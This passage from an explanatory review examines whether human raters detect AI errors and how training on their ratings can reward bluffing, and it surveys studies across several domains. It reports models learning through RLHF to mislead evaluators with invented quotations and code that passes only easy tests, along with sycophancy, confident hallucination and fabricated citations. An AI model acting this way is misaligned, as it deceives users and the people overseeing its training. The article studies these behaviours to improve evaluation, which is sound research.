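But the developer still has to know which programs those are. Lang and Forré don't require an exact model of the rater's beliefs. They accept a broader one if it is flexible enough to cover the real beliefs and is still complete. They tentatively propose building it from the internal representations of an AI model adapted to mimic human evaluators. This could help where people's values are uncertain. With the tax question, though, everyone already knows that the freelancer wants the correct rule, and the missing information is which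 answers state it.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

An assistant can also learn to bluff from tests that catch every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. The paper compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On this exam, a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess.

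In the formula, such an exam has d = 1 and h = 0. The threshold is then 1 / (1 − p), which is above 1 for any guess with some chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining even if every error is detected. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up favouring guessing even if they never train on the test questions.

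Pretraining leaves a model with many facts to guess about, such as strangers' birthdays, because it can't learn them from patterns as it can spelling. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all four models.

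Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how many points the model will lose for an error. If a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than L / (1 + L) likely to be right. With a 3-point penalty, for example, that threshold is 75%. When penalties were stated, abstaining on inconsistent answers improved the scores of all four models. The method also raised scores when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is weak evidence about humility. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

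This remedy depends on catching errors. If the grader misses some, guessing pays whenever p is above

1 − 1 / (d(1 + L))

With a penalty of 3 points and a grader that catches half of all errors, the confidence above which guessing beats abstaining drops from 75% to 50%. If the grader catches a quarter of errors or fewer, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A penalty can therefore discourage low-confidence guesses on a test with an answer key, but it is much less effective with ratings on a credence task.

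Some researchers doubt that incentives are the root cause of hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models. It relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match every computable function that might define the truth. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database, a calculator and the answer "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The disagreement is partly about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure to give the correct output. If it does, the proof applies to that program too, but a freelancer would still much rather receive "I don't know" than an invented tax rule.

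A more practical doubt is whether a model can tell when it is guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which post-training made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which fits the formula because many raters can recognise those.

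Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation on invented references, which look real to anyone who doesn't look them up. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three that had only been pretrained, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which references existed. The model scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

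But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references they didn't have. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare how often they invent sources.

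## How to test whether raters detect errors

A developer can measure the detection rate with a rater audit. Raters judge a set of answers in their usual way, and the developer compares their verdicts with gold labels, the best available verdicts on whether each answer is correct. The comparison shows how many wrong answers the raters approve, and therefore whether training on their ratings is likely to reward bluffing.

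### Running a rater audit

A developer who plans to train an assistant on annotators' ratings of tax answers should start with a random sample of real user questions, because a hand-picked sample can change the result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited an automatic checker that flags unsupported claims in answers about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. In a representative sample, 87% of the checker's flags were correct, but the figures for different versions of the answers shifted when the sample included extra hard cases. The labels in that audit came from AI models, but results can shift in the same way in an audit of people. Hard cases are still worth collecting if the developer reports them separately.

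Next, the developer needs gold labels. For tax questions, it could ask two accountants to check each answer independently, with as much time as they need and without seeing the ratings. A few labeling mistakes can make the raters look much worse than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If the accountants mislabel four right answers as wrong, the "wrong" group grows from 20 to 24, and the raters' approval of it rises from 10% to about 23%.

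The answers should come from the model currently in training. Mistakes that an older model makes or that staff insert by hand may be easier to spot. Since training can replace blatant errors with plausible ones, the developer should repeat the audit with new answers as training proceeds.

Raters should then work under their normal conditions, with the same instructions, pay, time limit and tools. If annotators usually spend two minutes on an answer and have no access to a legal database, a test that gives them an hour and a database won't measure how well they detect errors in their usual work. Telling them to look for errors can also affect the results. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that annotators' overall scores followed the errors more closely when the annotators had first worked through a list of error types. User ratings are harder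 to audit realistically, because a recruited participant doesn't have the user's problem or the user's reasons to care about it. For tax answers, for example, it would help to recruit people who have a tax question of their own.

The developer should report approval rates for right and wrong answers separately. The audit should also include some answers that admit doubt, since the incentive to bluff also depends on how often raters approve those. If raters normally choose between two answers, the audit can pair a right answer with a wrong one and count how often raters choose the wrong one.

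### How large an audit, and how to read it

An audit with 100 wrong answers measures the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. If raters catch half the errors, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. In the tax example, bluffing earned more reward on average when raters caught fewer than 57% of errors. A measured rate of 50% would not establish that raters fall below that threshold, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

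Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes 400 wrong answers. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the developer has to label about 2,000 answers to find that many. Having ten raters judge each of 100 wrong answers gives a less precise estimate than collecting one judgment on each of 1,000 wrong answers, because all ten raters may miss the same error for the same reason.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, determines how far approval can be trusted. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right and raters approve 90% of those, or 720. If the false positive rate is 65%, they also approve 130 of the 200 wrong answers. About 15% of the approved answers are wrong, only slightly better than the 20% in the original set. If the false positive rate is 10%, they approve 20 wrong answers, and about 3% of the approved answers are wrong.

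An overall accuracy figure would hide this. The raters who approve 65% of wrong answers still agree with the gold labels 79% of the time, but a rater who approved every answer unread would agree 80% of the time.

A developer can measure the false positive rate with fewer ratings by adding extra wrong answers to the sample. But it must use the real proportions of right and wrong answers when it calculates what share of approved answers are wrong.

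### An audit before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) checked raters' judgments against gold labels on two tasks, using answers from the same models before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it had chosen correctly. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The gold labels came from three to five people who had read without a time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average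 of 34.

The evaluators were better motivated than many annotators. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after dropping those who did very badly in a trial or simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, twice as much as for an incorrect one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program.

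The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

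| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become more convincing, but their correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

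The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both reading models invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, or its argument switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and produced quotations and statistics that supported its choice. In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was so clear that evaluators could easily find the mistake.

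Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

### What a re-examination found

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found problems in this work's code when they set out to extend it, and they describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer about 86–88% of the questions. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

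The reward models scored each argument without access to the story, using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. If a model can't find the correct answer and the reward model can't identify it either, training can teach the model little except how to persuade.

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%.

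To find out which change was responsible, they kept the newer model but cut the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from supplying the story. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and this no longer happened. The difference is small, though, since accuracy in the original experiment had fallen only from about 52% to about 50%.

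The re-examination covers one of the three training setups. It did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how well evaluators would judge the corrected model's answers. It also did not retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. It found that the software had cut off about 30% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. These faults are milder than those in the reading task, and their effect is unknown.

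According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was part of the design, because evaluators with little time can't check a long text, and judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole text either. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. Fluri and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other information to go on, and that the paper mentions neither choice. Another problem with the defence is that the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

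The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people on questions like these, and its effect sizes are probably too high. But the evaluators' verdicts still show how people judge polished wrong answers. The evaluators were screened and paid for accuracy and had the source text in front of them, yet they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The faulty setup also resembles a credence task more than the reading task it was meant to represent. Fluri and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment reveals how strong the incentive is in practice.

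### Assertive wording

An audit measures how many errors raters miss, but a developer also needs to know which features of an answer make raters miss more of them. The clearest way to test this is to keep the error the same and change one feature, such as the tone. Tone is worth testing because training can make a model sound confident far more easily than it can add knowledge.

Hosking and colleagues came close to this design. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

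| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every answer they marked really was wrong, they caught at most about 9% of the wrong assertive answers, 21% of those written without a special instruction and 57% of the cautious ones. These upper limits are estimates, because the researchers checked only some of the answers. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

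The crowdworkers were instructed to use Google or Wikipedia to check facts, but they earned 60 pence for checking two answers against a list of error types, which left little time for research. Separate groups of raters scored the answers for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. The correlation doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

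The models in that experiment date from 2023, but tone remains a poor guide to correctness in newer tests. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong, so a rater who trusted every unhedged answer would approve many errors.

### Agreement with the user

People may also rate an answer more highly because it agrees with them. Researchers call an assistant's tendency to seek approval this way sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching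 the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability that they would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and they also favoured truthful answers.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it persuasively. The researchers had selected the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts and didn't let the crowdworkers use the internet. The crowdworkers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Flattery can't explain this result, because the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's belief and sometimes couldn't tell which answer was true.

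A newer test found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. The share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture the values of people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

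Much of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of more than 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Cases where the user was wrong are more worrying, and the results there differ between collections. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

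Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging answers to their own prompts, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to choose as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, agreeable answers had an advantage of 7.8 points when the stakes were low and 16.3 points when they were high. In Anthropic's data, the advantage fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was rating. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the results of an audit of annotators also hold for users.

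### Length and citations

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

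In one set of experiments, the researchers showed each participant answers with explanations of different lengths. Some explanations ran to around 100 words, others were much shorter, and some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations. To measure whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to suggest that either was better.

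When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the numbers may differ for current models.

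Users of live systems also favour long answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI systems that could search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, so a positive coefficient means answers with more of that feature won more often. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall, but less than half as large for simple factual questions. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209.

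Longer answers with more sources may be better. To examine this, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many voters seem to have noticed the citations without opening them, although the study is correlational and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons.

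A developer could test this in an audit by replacing some of the supporting links with irrelevant ones and seeing whether approval falls.

### Expressed doubt

People become more cautious when an answer admits uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in the same answers with "I am sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises experiments in which expressions of uncertainty also made users more likely to check the information themselves.

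But users may dislike an answer that admits doubt even if it helps them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than genuine ones. Some apparently suspected that an answer was wrong and still preferred it to a refusal. An audit should therefore ask raters the same question they answer when producing training data. "Is this correct?" and "Are you happy with this answer?" can give different results, and a thumbs-up is closer to the second.

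Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported a bias against uncertain language in the human comparisons that developers use for RLHF. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers added expressions of uncertainty to answers and found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the one expressing uncertainty. A developer can run this test on its own reward model in an afternoon, without raters.

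Hedges also have to appear where the system is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system over several turns. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which the system was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the system's own uncertainty determined which turns had hedges, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones, and the researchers found no significant effect on acceptance.

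## Where users can judge answers and where they cannot

Nobody has run the same rater audit across all the subjects people ask assistants about. Separate experiments on writing, code, factual questions, health, law and personal finance don't all measure the same thing. Some test whether people prefer an AI's answer to a human's, others test whether people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a few test whether people end up worse off for following the AI's answers.

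These findings don't imply one another. Patients may prefer a chatbot's answers to a doctor's because the chatbot's are better. People who can't spot a wrong answer come to little harm if the assistant hardly ever gives one. Users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters most for choosing a training signal, but researchers have measured it least often.

### Writing and editing

If a user asks for a friendlier email, the user can judge as well as anyone whether the new version is friendlier. The user's ratings are less reliable when the text has to satisfy somebody else or preserve a particular meaning.

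Readers with different training want different things from a text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between excerpts by expert human writers and excerpts by an AI given only instructions and examples. On writing quality, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts about eight to one, while the general readers leaned towards the AI, choosing its excerpts in 50–62% of comparisons depending on the model. The general readers also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained readers scored 0.41. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports the same split. Average readers favoured the AI in both studies that used them, and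 literary experts favoured the human writers in both of theirs.

The gap between experts and lay readers can narrow when a model's writing improves. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to a prompted model's in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges had no clear preference. After further training on high-quality books, the model won 62.2% of the experts' comparisons and 68.9% of the lay judges'. The lay judges mostly rewarded text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One lay judge comparing imitations of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so the complaint reflected the judge's taste more than the imitation's faithfulness.

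When an assistant edits a text, a user who compares the two versions may not read closely enough to catch a shift in meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The essays came from a 2021 collection, so this result doesn't show whether writers would notice such changes. In a separate part of the study, people who relied heavily on AI were more likely to report that the text was less creative and not in their own voice, so users can see some of the losses.

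Users can only partly judge whether a text matches their own writing style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to match their personal style. Their judgments of how well they had done this correlated with a computer's measurements. But they rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as text they had written themselves, while the measurements showed traces of the AI's style in the drafts.

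### Everyday code

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from a question-and-answer site for programmers. Participants preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and found the human answers more correct overall. In the other 35%, they preferred ChatGPT's answer, and 77% of those preferred answers contained misinformation. Participants also overlooked much of the misinformation, but the 77% doesn't measure how often they detected it, because the figure depends on how many of ChatGPT's answers contained misinformation in the first place. If 77% of all the ChatGPT answers in the experiment did, participants choosing at random would have produced the same figure. If 90% did, participants were steering away from errors.

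*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured error detection directly. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. An OpenAI model had written an assertion for each function, which is a line of code that checks the function's result. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject a correct result for at least one valid input. Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. They did somewhat better than chance, since guessing at random would also catch half the incorrect assertions but would accept only half the correct ones.

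One of the incorrect assertions accompanied a function that returns the numbers two lists share. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. This is easy to miss when reading, but anyone who ran the assertion on a list with a repeated number would see it fail. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall. Programmers were more confident with inaccurate comments than with no comments, and less accurate than with exact ones.

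The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the programs they judged, and caught 52% to 70% of the wrong ones. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to running the code.

People who don't program have to judge AI-generated code by a description of what it does. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to list the flaws in eight AI analyses of sales data. The researchers had listed flaws in advance and added any valid ones that participants found. Participants did not catch any flaw consistently, even though every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes and the three best participants earned a bonus worth 75% of the base pay. When the AI looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried, nobody objected, although noticing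 this takes no technical knowledge.

Some of these errors were hard to see because of how the AI presented its work. In one task, the AI had to find the best price in a range but tested only one. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu broke the explanation into clearly separated steps, eight of nine new participants noticed. Adding technical alternatives to each step lowered that to four of nine. The groups were small, so only the large differences are informative.

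Errors in code can also surface later, when the program fails. In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described accepting AI code with little or no checking, which worked at first but later caused trouble. By then they had lost track of how the code worked and relied on AI to fix it. When asked about verification, one student described consulting a second AI model.

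*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company study of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), found less damage than these accounts suggest. After submitting a change with an AI label, developers submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers could not match fixes to the files that needed them, and they call the result suggestive. The result is consistent with reviewers and automatic tests catching most serious errors, or with errors appearing more than two weeks after a change, which the study did not track.

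### Factual questions with sources

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people from the US population. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked answers, for example against other websites. These are self-reports, however, and in Miroyan and colleagues' comparison of AI search systems, many voters seem not to have opened the citations they rewarded.

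Links to sources can help users spot a wrong answer, but they can also raise approval of it when nobody opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which seeing sources made people more confident in the AI's answers. Verifying the sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on answers they should have rejected.

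How well users can judge an answer also depends on the form of the evidence they see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Those who saw the relevant passages judged the answers about as well as those who saw the full text, and did so faster. An AI-written explanation also saved time, but it made participants less likely to detect errors.

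The best figures for how often people detect wrong answers come from the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators caught 53–59% of the untrained models' wrong answers and 30–35% of the trained models'. The passages were long, so a user confirming one date from one short page should do much better, but none of these studies measured that.

### Health

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people judge medical answers from doctors and from AI. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers used these ratings to select 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, along with 30 doctors' answers. Each of 96 lay participants judged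 ten of these 90 answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

| Source of the answer | Lay participants who called it valid | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

If low-accuracy answers count as wrong, the participants detected 13% of the wrong answers and rejected 5% of the accurate ones. At these rates, users would approve 89% of the answers from an assistant whose confident medical answers were right only 30% of the time, and 95% from one that was always right. The better assistant would get higher ratings, but a small difference in style could easily outweigh a six-point lead. The participants found even the inaccurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which contained typing errors.

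The accuracy labels in this study are less certain than the percentages suggest. An answer could be put in the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians marked it "maybe", even if none called it wrong. The physicians also knew which answers came from an AI. Other physicians who judged the same material without knowing this found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', so the original labels may have been too harsh on the AI. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers that lay participants approved may therefore have been acceptable.

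Current models make fewer obvious mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians flagged hallucinations in less than 1% of each chatbot's answers. They still found clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, while the lay ratings were uniformly favourable. Ten people, mostly in their twenties, can't represent patients in general, but the result fits the earlier one.

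When an assistant makes fewer errors, its answers do less harm on average, but ratings become less informative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If raters behave like Shekar and colleagues' participants, they would reject about three of the wrong answers and 49 of the right ones. Only about one in 20 rejected answers would be wrong, so a developer who trained on the rejections would mostly teach the assistant to avoid correct answers.

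Raters with medical training miss errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked a mix of medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to mark errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. GPT-5 also checked the answers for errors. Medical experts then judged 834 sections of the answers. In nearly all of these sections, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The annotators had flagged about 17% of the sections that the experts judged to contain an error.

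But the experts were not fully reliable either. Where two of them judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of professional fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Among 114 sections with two expert verdicts, the experts agreed that there was no error in only two. They had also read notes about the suspected errors before giving their final verdicts, which may have made them too ready to find one. The 17% could therefore be too low. The near-absence of hallucinations in newer chatbots is also somewhat doubtful, because a single physician reading an answer once may overlook a subtle hallucination.

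None of these studies followed what people did with the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues came closer in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in which 1,298 adults in the UK acted out written medical scenarios. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

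| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

Much of the loss came from the conversations between users and chatbots. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Users also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been about 34% accurate,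 so the users' own judgement added little. In some transcripts, though, users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

The study suggests that chatbots can leave people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong than an internet search does, but it found no evidence that they lead people to the wrong level of care more often. Participants were role-playing and the models are now old, so the size of these effects may differ for sick people using a current assistant.

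### Law

The best-known legal result concerns only preference. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT-4o and specialist lawyers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Fifty participants who didn't know who had written the advice gave the AI's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people repeated the result, with a smaller gap of 7.08 to 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally.

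The AI's answers were shorter on average, so length can't explain the preference. They were also harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

In a third experiment, 110 participants guessed which answers came from a lawyer. Given one answer of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recognising a lawyer's style is a different skill from recognising a correct statement of the law, so this result does not show that lay people can judge legal advice, although it is sometimes taken that way.

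Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show that people preferred wrong advice or that the lawyers' advice was better. But the answers did differ in substance. For example, one homeowner asked about a fence after the council had refused permission and objected to its colour and material. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special protections apply to the property. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build, and would probably never learn that the advice was wrong.

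A developer could turn this into a rater audit cheaply. The questions and answers are public, and two further lawyers could label them.

### Personal finance

Financial advice is hard for clients to judge because good advice has to fit the individual client. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based their investment advice mainly on the client's stated tolerance for risk and largely ignored age, income and when the client would need the money. A client who claims to be comfortable with risk and receives a risky portfolio can see that the two match, but may not realize that they can't afford the losses.

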